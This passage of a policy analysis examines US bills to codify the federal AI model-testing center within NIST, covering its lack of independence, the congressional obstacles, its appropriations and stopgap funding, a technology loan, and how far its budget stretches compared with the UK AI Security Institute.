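The timetable is tight. If the secretary used all the time allowed, the director would take office about five months after enactment and then have seven months to write the rules, collect comments and license enough auditors before developers had to hire them. The scheme would expire two years after that deadline, which would leave time for about four rounds of audits.

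The draft's confidentiality clause may also conflict with its enforcement plan. The clause bars governments from regulating a company based on information the company provides for the center's statutory duties. Those duties include reviewing audits and referring problems to the attorney general. A developer could argue that the clause bars the use of its audit material against it, so the sponsors would need to write an exception.

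### Whether any bill would make the center independent

None of the four texts, in its provisions on the center, includes any of the usual legal protections for an independent body:

- **A fixed term.** No text sets one for the center's director.
- **For-cause protection.** No text limits the reasons for dismissal, such as to neglect of duty. When a statute lets an official appoint someone and does not mention removal, the same official can generally remove that person.
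- **A budget request sent directly to Congress.** No text allows one. The House texts require an annual report that includes the center's budget, but it is due after the president has submitted his own request.
- **A right to publish without clearance.** No text prevents a superior from reviewing or holding back a finding before its release. H.R. 9363 lets the director choose to publish but does not exempt that choice from review.

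Some weaker provisions would still help. H.R. 9363 and the draft require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. They would also let the director send assessments "directly" to the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That would make it harder for a secretary to keep an alarming result from the president's advisers. The public and Congress might still not learn of it, because both offices serve the president.

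H.R. 8516 instead relies on *scientific integrity*, meaning rules against suppressing or distorting research. A 2007 law already requires NIST to follow such rules. The bill would apply them expressly to the center and its consortium, and let employees, outside researchers and the public report violations anonymously. This is the only provision in the four texts aimed at interference with the center's science. But NIST's director would be responsible for enforcing it while also running the center or choosing who does, and the bill provides no penalty or outside investigator.

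The annual report to Congress would come from the secretary under H.R. 9363, from NIST's director under H.R. 8516, and from the center's own director under the draft. The draft would also require the center's director to tell Congress where his legal powers fall short. He could use these reports to describe problems that a secretary might prefer to leave out, but the draft does not stop the department or the White House from editing them first.

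Both H.R. 9363 and the draft also require the director to consult the White House science office, several departments and the intelligence agencies on the testing itself. Consultation can improve a test, especially for weapons risks, where outside expertise and classified information matter. It also gives political officials a chance to object before the test begins, although the director does not need their approval.

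Suppose Congress had passed H.R. 9363, and the center found that an unreleased American model could help an amateur disable a power grid. The director could take the result directly to the National Security Council and decide to publish it. The secretary could not lawfully abolish the center in response, but he could order the director to wait and replace a director who refused. He could then choose a successor who, using the same statutory discretion, considered publication inappropriate.

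### The optional study on moving the center

The 16 June text of H.R. 9363 also says that, if the secretary considers it appropriate, he "may conduct" a study on moving the center out of NIST. The study would weigh the advantages and disadvantages of transferring the center to another agency in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency within the department. It would also recommend funding and any additional powers.

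The bill sets no deadline for starting or finishing the study. Once it is complete, the secretary would have 30 days to send it to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The study alone would not allow him to move the center, since the statute would still place it in NIST.

Either move would leave the center under the secretary. As a separate agency, the center might have a more visible budget and one less layer of management, but it would lose whatever protection it gets from being part of a scientific institution with a long record of technical work. The study need not consider moving the center out of the department, and the official who would write the study would lose authority under such a move.

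### A different approach in November 2026

The American AI Security Act, a bill from November 2026, would make government reviews of AI models mandatory and assign them to the NSA, building on the agency's role under Trump's June order. Developers can now refuse a test, a weakness that the codification bills mostly do not address.

Choosing the NSA would not in itself make the testers more independent. The agency is part of the Defense Department, and its director also answers to a cabinet secretary and the president. Much of its work is classified, so outsiders might learn less about its results than they do about the center's.

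Congress could pass this bill alongside one of the others, since a mandatory security review does not rule out voluntary tests by the center. Developers might still want the center's technical advice before the NSA reviews their models. But they would have less reason to spend time on a second, optional government test, so the center could have fewer models to examine even if its place in law were secure.

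## Why no codification bill has passed

Committees in both chambers have approved bills to codify the center, but neither the full House nor the full Senate has voted on one. Few members of Congress have argued against codification itself. The bills have stalled because of state AI laws, money and a crowded calendar. Congress also has no deadline, because the center keeps operating without a statute.

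### The first attempt, in 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee approved Young and Cantwell's first bill on 31 July 2024. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the bill passed by voice vote in a package with several others, so no tally shows who opposed it. The House Science Committee approved nine AI bills, including H.R. 9497, on 11 September, Axios (2024) reported. Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican and then the committee's chair, assured members that the bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements", according to FedScoop.

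In October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits urged congressional leaders to establish the institute in law by the end of the year. Cantwell did not formally report the amended Senate bill until December, and the Congress ended on 3 January 2025 without a floor vote on either bill.

Trump's victory in November probably hurt the bills' chances too, since Biden had created the institute. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order as a hindrance to innovation. Ted Cruz of Texas, then the top Republican on the Senate committee, had sought language to stop agencies from pressing developers to design AI systems for equity. These objections were more to Biden's AI policy than to testing models for weapons risks, but a bill to make his institute permanent was easy to attack.

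### Support in 2026

Young and Cantwell tried again on 26 February 2026, joined by John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements published by Young's office, shows that the bill had wide support. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wanted NIST to write benchmarks and assess national security risks, and complained that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the center's staff and money. Transformer later put the gap at almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors stronger safeguards, praised the bill's standards work and its testbeds at the national laboratories.

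An industry association and a safety advocate could back the same bill partly because all its provisions for developers are voluntary. Transformer argued that codifying the center would help shield it from political influence and that the added stability might attract talent.

In the House, Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the Science Committee. The committee approved it 29–0 a week later, according to its markup record, and adopted three Democratic amendments by voice vote. The amendments cover standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

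The two parties gave different reasons for voting yes. In the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, Republicans stressed that the bill keeps NIST out of regulation and enforcement. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's top Democrat, called the bill "critical legislation" for measuring the risks of advanced AI.

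The White House has been friendly but has not so far pushed the bill. At a House hearing in July, Obernolte asked Kratsios whether the center had enough resources. Kratsios argued for more money rather than for codification. He said the center "can certainly benefit from more", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, because people who can test frontier models earn far more in industry. He wanted an organization that could recruit them for "tours of duty".

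### The $100 million amendment

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year, which its sponsor considered too little. Accounts differ on what happened when he tried to raise the figure. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that a procedural rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them.

The markup record contradicts this. It lists amendment 074, Obernolte's proposal to "increase authorization levels for the Center to $100 million", as withdrawn. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists it as "offered and withdrawn". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but then dropped the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts.

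Members did withhold some other amendments. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centers if she offered hers. In her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), Lofgren made a similar complaint about several Democratic proposals.

The larger sum had support from both parties. Lofgren said she would have voted for it, and Babin thought the center should perhaps get even more. But in the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he warned against authorizing the center in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". He was most likely cautious because House Republican leaders set conditions that bills must meet before they schedule a vote.

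### The limit on authorized sums

Transformer described the limit as a $20 million ceiling imposed by the House Appropriations Committee. The limit's text appears in the House Majority Leader's *119th Congress Floor Protocols*, which guide the leadership's scheduling and are not standing rules of the House. A member can still introduce a bill with a higher figure, and a committee can still approve it, but the bill may never get a floor vote.

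Under the protocols, a bill that authorizes more money for a program must cut the authorization of another program by the same amount. A sponsor can avoid the cut by keeping the authorization within either the program's most recent enacted appropriation or the amount in the latest regular spending bill that the House Appropriations Committee has passed. The center's enacted appropriation for fiscal 2026 was up to $10 million, so a ceiling of $20 million presumably comes from the committee's bill.

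Bills on the fast track, known as *suspension of the rules*, face further conditions. The table shows how the main ones apply to H.R. 9363 as the committee considered it and to the version Obernolte wanted.

| Leadership's condition | At $20 million a year | At $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| The bill states an exact sum | Met | Met |
| The program or its funding expires within about seven years | Met | Met |
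| Any increase is matched by a cut elsewhere | No cut needed if House appropriators approved $20 million | Cut needed |
| Fast track only: estimated cost of no more than $100 million, unless offset | Borderline | Far over |

It is unclear whether the bill meets the fourth condition, because its authorizations add up to more than $100 million but a cost estimate counts expected spending rather than authorized sums. Republican rules also keep a bill off the fast track if it creates a new program without shrinking or ending another of at least equal size. The sponsors could argue that the center already exists, though the bill's text would "establish" it.

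A majority of the elected Republican leadership can waive the fast-track rules, so the limit is a political obstacle rather than a legal one. Obernolte could also have looked for a program to cut, but that would have angered the program's supporters.

### State AI laws and the eight committees

The dispute over state laws has been a bigger obstacle to codification. Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, released on 4 June, combined codification with *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but not how people use them. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, puts the center first in Title I, which also contains the preemption clause.

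House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze, fearing that technology companies would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court. The signatories included Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill had died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since said that three years is "a lifetime in AI", as quoted in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

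Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of erasing them. But Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argues that companies need one set of rules for all 50 states, and that conflicting laws burden small firms most. His case is hard to make in Congress, where the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

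None of these people was arguing about the center. But the draft would also codify it, and Transformer judged that the preemption clause had "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress.

The draft's breadth created a second problem. Its 269 pages covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, workforce programs and safety rules. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the House would therefore have referred it to as many as eight committees. Any of them could have delayed it. On the fast track, the lead committee's chair must also certify that the chairs of all the others have cleared the bill.

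The sponsors therefore split the draft into 11 bills. (Saxena's article reports that 11 cleared the Science Committee in July, but the committee's record lists 10, all approved on 25 June.) Codification went into H.R. 9363, which contains no preemption clause and was referred only to the Science Committee. The safety rules and the preemption clause went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July and which is before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

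The split separated codification from both disputes, at least for a while. In September, Obernolte said the pieces could be recombined into a single bill for a floor vote in December. A package might get more attention from House leaders than a small bill about one office, but it would also involve the other committees again and, if it included the FRONTIER Act, revive the fight over state laws.

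### Floor time

H.R. 9363 probably has the votes to pass the House. A motion to suspend the rules needs a two-thirds majority, which should not be hard to reach for a bill that no committee member opposed, and the majority leader's protocols favor bills with a recorded committee vote. The Speaker decides whether to allow the motion, and in this Congress he can normally allow it only on Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). The House also dropped an older provision that had allowed such motions during the last six days of a Congress.

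In mid-September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, but Congress left for the election campaign. One of the Democrats, Sam Liccardo of California, said he had not "seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet".

Johnson's party has made time for bills it considers more important. Neenan (2026) reports in *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* that on 30 November the House Rules Committee voted 8–5 to send a package speeding up federal construction permits to the floor, although the top House Democrat was urging his members to oppose it. An uncontroversial bill on the center would have taken less of the House's time, but no leader had made it a priority.

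### The position in December 2026

At the start of December, Obernolte's combined bill had not reached the House floor. The other possible route was the annual defense authorization act. Congress almost always passes that act, and members often attach unrelated measures to it. The 2020 law that gave NIST most of its AI powers passed this way, as a division of the defense act for fiscal 2021.

This year's defense act is itself at risk of failing. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A month later, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) called the act's future uncertain, with the two parties far apart on total defense spending. Negotiations were still under way on 1 December. The AI measures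 that members were trying to attach concerned chip exports to China, and none of those named in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) would codify the center.

S. 3952, H.R. 8516, H.R. 9363, the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act will lapse if they have not become law when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text that day, but the committees would have to vote again, and the earlier 29–0 vote would only be evidence of past support.

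### The new Democratic majorities

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, counting allied independents. They will set their own conditions for floor votes, so they can drop the limit that held H.R. 9363 to $20 million. Lofgren, who backed the larger sum, is the Science Committee's senior Democrat, and Cantwell has sponsored codification in two Congresses in a row.

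So far, the incoming majority has talked more about investigations and binding rules than about codifying the center. Its members have promised inquiries into chip exports, Nvidia and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would remain in force, which could resolve the Democrats' main objection to the June draft. Obernolte, the Republican who did most to advance codification, has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

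Some Democrats also consider voluntary testing inadequate. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey argues that such testing cannot replace national security oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under the bill, the NSA would conduct reviews according to Commerce Department regulations, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. Members who share Gottheimer's view may see little point in using floor time to codify a center that has no power to compel developers.

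Congressional leaders have not decided who would handle such bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. The bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members, plans to help write legislation. One of its chairs, George Whitesides, added the amendment on automated AI research to H.R. 9363.

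Democrats cannot pass a statute alone. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so they need at least four Republicans, and they are well short of the two-thirds majorities required to override a veto by Trump. A bill for a voluntary center with a modest budget could probably still become law, since Republicans on the Science Committee have already voted for one. A bill that gave the center compulsory powers or protected its director from dismissal would be much harder to get past Trump, who has rejected mandatory licensing and now controls the center himself.

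## How much money the center gets and who controls it

The center can operate without a codification bill because Congress pays for it through NIST's annual appropriation. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. But Congress gave that figure as a maximum in its instructions to NIST. Officials at NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House decide how much of the money the center can spend, and when.

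### What Congress has provided since 2024

| Fiscal year | The center | NIST in total | NIST without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | $1,460 million | $1,157 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | $1,157 million | $1,157 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | $1,847 million | $1,184 million |
| 2027 | Undecided; about the 2026 rate until 11 December | Undecided | Undecided |

The NIST totals come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials. *Earmarks* are funds that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects, such as a university laboratory. They pass through NIST's accounts, but NIST cannot spend them on its own work.

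Most of the changes in NIST's total funding come from earmarks, which accounted for $663 million of the $690 million increase in 2026. Congress also added $40 million for repairs to NIST's buildings but cut the research budget, which pays for the center, by $13 million. The center's $10 million is about 1.2% of the research budget.

President Biden sent Congress his 2024 budget request in March 2023, eight months before the department announced the institute, so the request included no money for it. Congress later gave NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute, while cutting the agency's overall budget by nearly 12%, FedScoop reported. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Obernolte asked for another $10 million but did not get it. For fiscal 2025, Congress passed a full-year *continuing resolution*, a stopgap law that keeps funding near the previous year's level.

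### The requests for 2026 and 2027

| NIST's total | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | $832 million | $854 million |
| House appropriators | $1.28 billion | $1.30 billion |
| Senate appropriators | $1.6 billion | Draft bill released 12 November 2026 |
| Final | $1.85 billion | None by 3 December 2026 |

Trump wanted to cut NIST's budget sharply for fiscal 2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* named AI as a priority but requested no increase for any program. A House subcommittee rejected the cut and approved $1.28 billion, according to MeriTalk. The Senate committee approved $1.6 billion (Friedman, 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*). In January 2026, the House passed a compromise 397–28 and the Senate passed it 82–15.

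In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asked to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $27 million. This was the only program increase in the request, which would cut NIST's quantum research by 32% and its biotechnology research by 35%.

A later edition of the slides, Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* of June 2026, gives the increase as $17 million and the new total as $28 million. The difference from the earlier edition probably comes from inflation. NIST's whole AI program would grow by $17 million compared with what Congress provided in 2026, or by $16 million after adjusting for rising costs.

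The administration would spend about $11 million of the extra money on rapid tests of American and foreign models, and the other $5 million on research and on publishing evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". With the increase, NIST aims for the center to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without it, the center would publish four in 2027.

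The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill kept NIST's manufacturing program, which Trump wanted to end, but gave the agency's own research slightly less than he had requested. If the committee gave the center $20 million, as the limit on H.R. 9363 suggests, the center's budget would double while NIST's research budget fell by $118 million.

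In April, a coalition that included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and several AI safety groups asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the center. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), described the center's $10 million as "allocated", although Congress had promised only "up to" that amount.

### How a dollar reaches the center

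The center has no appropriation of its own. Its money is part of NIST's account for scientific and technical research, within a program on "critical and emerging technology". The center does not even appear on the organization charts in NIST's 2027 submission. Each extra dollar in the 2027 request therefore has to pass through several hands:

1. **NIST.** The agency's director and budget office decide how much to seek for the center and how much for NIST's other laboratories. They can ask for less than the center wants, and the center has no separate route to Congress.
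2. **The Commerce Department.** The secretary's staff compare the request with the department's priorities. They can cut it, increase it or change its purpose.
3. **The White House budget office.** The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then does the same for the president. Its decisions become the president's request, which agency officials normally have to defend in public, even if they had wanted more.
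4. **Congress.** Appropriations subcommittees in each chamber write a bill and their instructions for dividing the money. The chambers must agree on a final text, and the president must sign it. Congress can reduce the center's share, increase it, attach conditions or delay everything by failing to pass a bill.
5. **The spend plan.** NIST drafts a plan for dividing what it has received. The department and OMB review the plan before the appropriations committees see it, as a diagram by NIST shows. They can shift money away from the center or hold the plan back.
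6. **Release of the money.** OMB releases appropriations in portions, often by quarter, and can attach conditions. It can slow the center's spending without changing the annual total.
7. **The center.** Its director chooses which people, contracts and computing to pay for, within the approved plan. NIST's central offices handle the hiring and purchasing, so a freeze or a backlog there can leave money unspent.

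The secretary can therefore influence the center's budget both before and after Congress votes. Raman, who is director of NIST and acting director of the center, can also influence it at both stages. He has to weigh the center's needs against those of laboratories whose work ranges from atomic clocks to fire safety.

Congress required fiscal 2026 spend plans within 45 days of the appropriations bill becoming law, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Trump signed the bill in January, so NIST's plan was due by mid-March at the latest. Gates and Szakal listed the plan as under executive branch review on 27 March and again on 16 June. If the June listing was current, the executive branch was still reviewing how to divide the year's money with less than four months of the fiscal year left.

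NIST also had $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38 million of it to salaries, contracts and other costs, according to its 2027 submission. Vacancies explain some of the difference, since the program had 81 positions but employed the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. NIST can carry unspent research money into the next year, so it does not necessarily lose the money. But if the center postpones a test for a year, the test may come too late for the model it was meant to examine.

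Officials can also use the budget to control how the center spends its money. In the 2027 submission, NIST said it would follow new government-wide guidance under which federal money could pay for publishing research only if a statute required it or a federal agency approved it in advance. The center could still publish with permission, but officials would have another chance to refuse.

### Why "up to $10 million" guarantees nothing

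In the explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, which describes how agencies should divide their lump sums, congressional appropriators gave NIST "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" for work through the center.

The first phrase sets a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole, and the second sets a maximum for the center. NIST could follow both instructions by giving the center $3 million and spending $52 million on other AI research. It would have more trouble justifying $15 million for the center, even if officials agreed that it needed the money.

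NIST's 2027 submission puts the center's existing budget at $11 million, $1 million more than the statement allows, so the ceiling may not be exact in practice. The submission gives no breakdown, but NIST may have added money from its general AI budget or counted costs that Congress did not have in mind.

An explanatory statement is not a law. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had used part of a lump-sum appropriation to treat disabled Native American children in the Southwest, and it had told Congress about the program for years. In 1985 it ended the program and reassigned the staff to a nationwide one, and families sued.

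The Court ruled unanimously that judges could not review this choice under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge agency decisions. When Congress appropriates a lump sum, the agency may decide how to divide it, as long as it carries out its statutory duties and obeys any limits in the law itself. Committee reports and similar documents show what Congress expected, but they are not legally binding.

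Under this ruling, a lawsuit against NIST for giving the center too little money would probably fail, since no statute requires NIST to fund it. Even without a codification bill, Congress could set a legal minimum for the year by writing "not less than $10 million for the center" into the appropriations act.

Agencies still usually follow explanatory statements because they have to return to the same committees for money the next year. The justices noted that an agency that ignores Congress's expectations may face "grave political consequences". Appropriators also added protections to the 2026 agreement. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies need the committees' prior approval to cut or redirect money for any program the statement lists.

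That rule protects the center less than it protects a program with a fixed sum. If NIST spends $6 million on the center, it can argue that it has not cut anything, because $6 million is within "up to $10 million". Presidents have also long disputed whether committees can veto spending decisions, since the Supreme Court struck down a similar congressional veto in 1983. The committees could hold a hearing or write a stricter instruction into the next bill, but the year's testing would be over by then.

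### What stopgap funding does to a growing office

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a regular appropriation. Trump had signed a continuing resolution on 2 September that runs through 11 December. By 30 November, none of the year's 12 spending bills had become law, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The House had passed three and the Senate none. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its draft covering the Commerce Department until 12 November.

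Another continuing resolution is the most likely outcome. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate committee, said in November that nobody was talking about finishing the regular bills (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The White House has suggested an extension through 31 March. Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to chair the House committee in January, prefers February (CBS News, *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). Lawmakers had not settled the matter by 3 December (The Rio Times, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*, 2026). If they pass nothing, most of the center's staff will probably have to stop work on 12 December.

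A continuing resolution keeps an established office running but is a poor way to fund one that needs to grow. At an annual rate of $10 million, the center gets about $2 million for the 72 days to 11 December. At the $27 million the president requested, it would have received $5.3 million. If Congress extends the resolution to the end of March, the center will have had about $5 million for half the fiscal year instead of $13.5 million.

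NIST cannot safely offer someone a permanent job that depends on an increase Congress may never approve, and it has little reason to sign a long contract for computing when its funding expires in a few weeks. Continuing resolutions also generally bar agencies from starting new activities. NIST might argue that testing more models continues the center's existing work, but it would still need money for the 34 extra posts in the request.

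NIST assumed that filling those 34 posts would take time, so it budgeted for an average of nine months' work from each in 2027, or the equivalent of about 25 full-time employees. If NIST can't start paying new staff until April, 34 people could provide at most the equivalent of 17 full-time employees before the fiscal year ends, and the center's budget would grow faster than the center could use it.

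Congress can make exceptions, known as *anomalies*, to give a program more money during a continuing resolution. The White House sent Congress a list of the exceptions it wanted in November. The items that CBS News and Trapnell describe include missile defense, wildfire suppression and NASA's Artemis moon program, but not the center. The center apparently was not among the administration's main priorities for the continuing resolution, although Kratsios supported more funding.

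A delay into 2027 could still help the center. Democrats would then write the final bill, though they would need Trump's signature and some Republican votes in the Senate. They also want more control over how the executive branch spends money. DeLauro wants to block a proposed White House rule that she says would give political appointees more power over federal spending, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) by the law firm Akin. Akin expects her and Patty Murray, the incoming chair of the Senate committee, to also seek limits on *pocket rescissions*, in which the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress has to respond. Such limits would protect the center's funds from the White House, but the department could still give the center less than its maximum.

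### The $10 million technology loan

The center's one other large source of money has been the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which pays for technology projects across the government. In July 2024, the General Services Administration announced $10 million from the fund for the institute (GSA, 2024). The money was for tools to evaluate AI models, tests of models and their safeguards, and guidance to help agencies adopt AI.

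Stevens called this money a "one-time grant", GSA called it an investment, and Transformer called it a loan split across two years. Budget records suggest that Transformer was right about the two-year split. NIST received $5.7 million from GSA for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2024 and $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. The transfers total exactly $10 million, so they are almost certainly the TMF money. NIST had not committed any of the first transfer when fiscal 2024 ended, about two months after the announcement.

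By April 2026, the Technology Modernization Fund had transferred the full $10 million to NIST, which had committed $6.2 million of it, according to the fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. The remaining money, about $3.8 million, could supplement the center's regular budget but could not replace it for long.

NIST probably has to repay some of the money, though it is unclear how much. Agencies normally repay the TMF from their own budgets over several years. But this project used money from the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, and the fund's managers relaxed repayment requirements for projects funded by that act. The fund's page lists the project's repayment status as "20%" without explaining the figure. It could mean that NIST has repaid a fifth of what it owes or that it has to repay only a fifth of the total. In the second case, NIST would repay $2 million of the $10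 million the center got.

NIST has to make any repayment from its own budget, and it could take the money from the center's share. If NIST had to repay the full $10 million over five years and took it all from the center, the center would lose $2 million a year, a fifth of its appropriation.

The loan gave the institute, within a year of its founding, money that the appropriations committees had declined to provide. Because officials from OMB, GSA and other agencies choose the fund's projects, the loan did not make the institute more independent of the executive branch. The money was for a particular purpose and a limited time, so it was better suited to building test software than to hiring permanent staff, whose salaries continue after a loan runs out.

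### What $10 million buys

NIST's 2027 submission includes salaries for the 34 posts it wants to add, so it is possible to estimate how far the center's current budget goes. The estimate below makes five assumptions:

- The center receives the full $10 million.
- Each technical employee earns about $153,000, the average for the 29 technical posts in the request.
- Benefits add 37%, as in the request, which brings the cost of each employee to about $210,000 a year.
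- Managers, administrators, travel and contracts other than computing take $2 million.
- An advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour to rent from a cloud company. Prices vary, so this is only a round number for illustration.

| Technical staff | Cost of staff | Left for computing | Chips rented all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.1 million | $5.9 million | About 225 |
| 20 | $4.2 million | $3.8 million | About 145 |
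| 30 | $6.3 million | $1.7 million | About 65 |
| 38 | $8.0 million | Almost nothing | None |

With 30 technical staff, the center could assign a few people each to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, foreign models and hijacking attacks on agents. It could also keep about 65 chips running all year, which is enough to run and test large open-weight models but far too few to train a frontier model.

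The cost of a test depends mainly on how often the testers repeat it. Suppose the center gives a model 200 cybersecurity tasks and lets it try each one ten times, at $25 a try. The test would cost $50,000, so $1.7 million would pay for 34 such tests a year. Longer tasks could cost much more, because an AI agent may work for hours on each try. The center can save money if developers give it free access to their models, but it then depends on them for computing as well as for access.

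If each technical employee cost twice as much, still less than many AI companies pay, the same $8 million would cover only 19 people and no computing.

NIST planned to spend the 2027 increase differently from the example, with only 32% of the $16 million going to salaries and benefits. The largest other items were $3 million for research and development contracts and $2.1 million for other outside services, followed by $1.9 million for communications and utilities and $1.8 million for equipment. If the center divided its present $10 million in the same proportions, it could pay about 16 people, 13 of them technical, and would buy much of its expertise and equipment from outside.

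If the other assumptions stay the same and a fifth of the budget goes to overhead, $27 million would let the center employ 60 technical staff and rent about 340 chips all year. It could test several models at once, repeat surprising results and keep specialists in subjects that are not currently urgent. With $10 million, it has to choose between these, and an urgent test requested by the White House may displace one that the center's own scientists consider more important.

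### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The center's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has far more money, though published estimates of the gap differ. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts the British budget at about eight times the center's, while Transformer puts the institute's funding at "almost six times" the center's.

The two comparisons give different ratios mostly because only one includes money from the TMF loan. The Associated Press counted only the center's $10 million annual allocation, which implies a budget of about $80 million for the British institute. Transformer added half of the loan to the appropriation, for a total of $15 million, which implies a British budget of just under $90 million.

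If both had used $10 million, the ratios would have been about eight and almost nine. With $15 million, they would have been a little over five and almost six. If Paul Lekas was counting only the appropriation, his tenfold figure would imply a British budget of about $100 million.

The $10 million figure is better for comparing regular budgets, because Congress has provided about that much every year and the loan was temporary. Transformer's total is closer to what the center could spend in one year, but it probably overstates the loan's contribution to fiscal 2026. The fund had transferred all the money by the end of fiscal 2025, so the amount left for fiscal 2026 depended on how quickly the center had spent the first part. None of the totals includes free help, such as the work of specialists from other agencies in the TRAINS taskforce.

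The proposed increases would narrow the gap with the British budget. If that budget stayed between $80 million and $90 million, it would be at least four times the center's budget at $20 million a year and about three times at $27 million. The center's budget would be larger only if it rose to something like the $100 million that Obernolte favors. At the American prices in the example above, $80 million would pay for 150 technical staff and leave enough to rent more than 1,200 chips all year.

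## Hiring, the 2025 workforce cuts and the staff that remain

More money would let the center pay more testers, but it would still have to find experts willing to work for a government salary and get permission to hire them. The center hires through NIST. Under 15 U.S.C. 275, the commerce secretary appoints all of NIST's employees except NIST's director, so the center's director has no statutory power to appoint anyone. In practice, the secretary leaves most hiring decisions to NIST officials.

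### Permanent and term employees

A permanent federal job has no end date. After a probationary period, the agency generally needs a reason such as poor performance or misconduct to dismiss an employee, though it can also abolish the job. A term appointment gives similar protection but ends on a set date. In a notice for the center's Frontier Assessment team, NIST offered an appointment that it could extend for up to four years. After that, the employee would have to compete for a new one.

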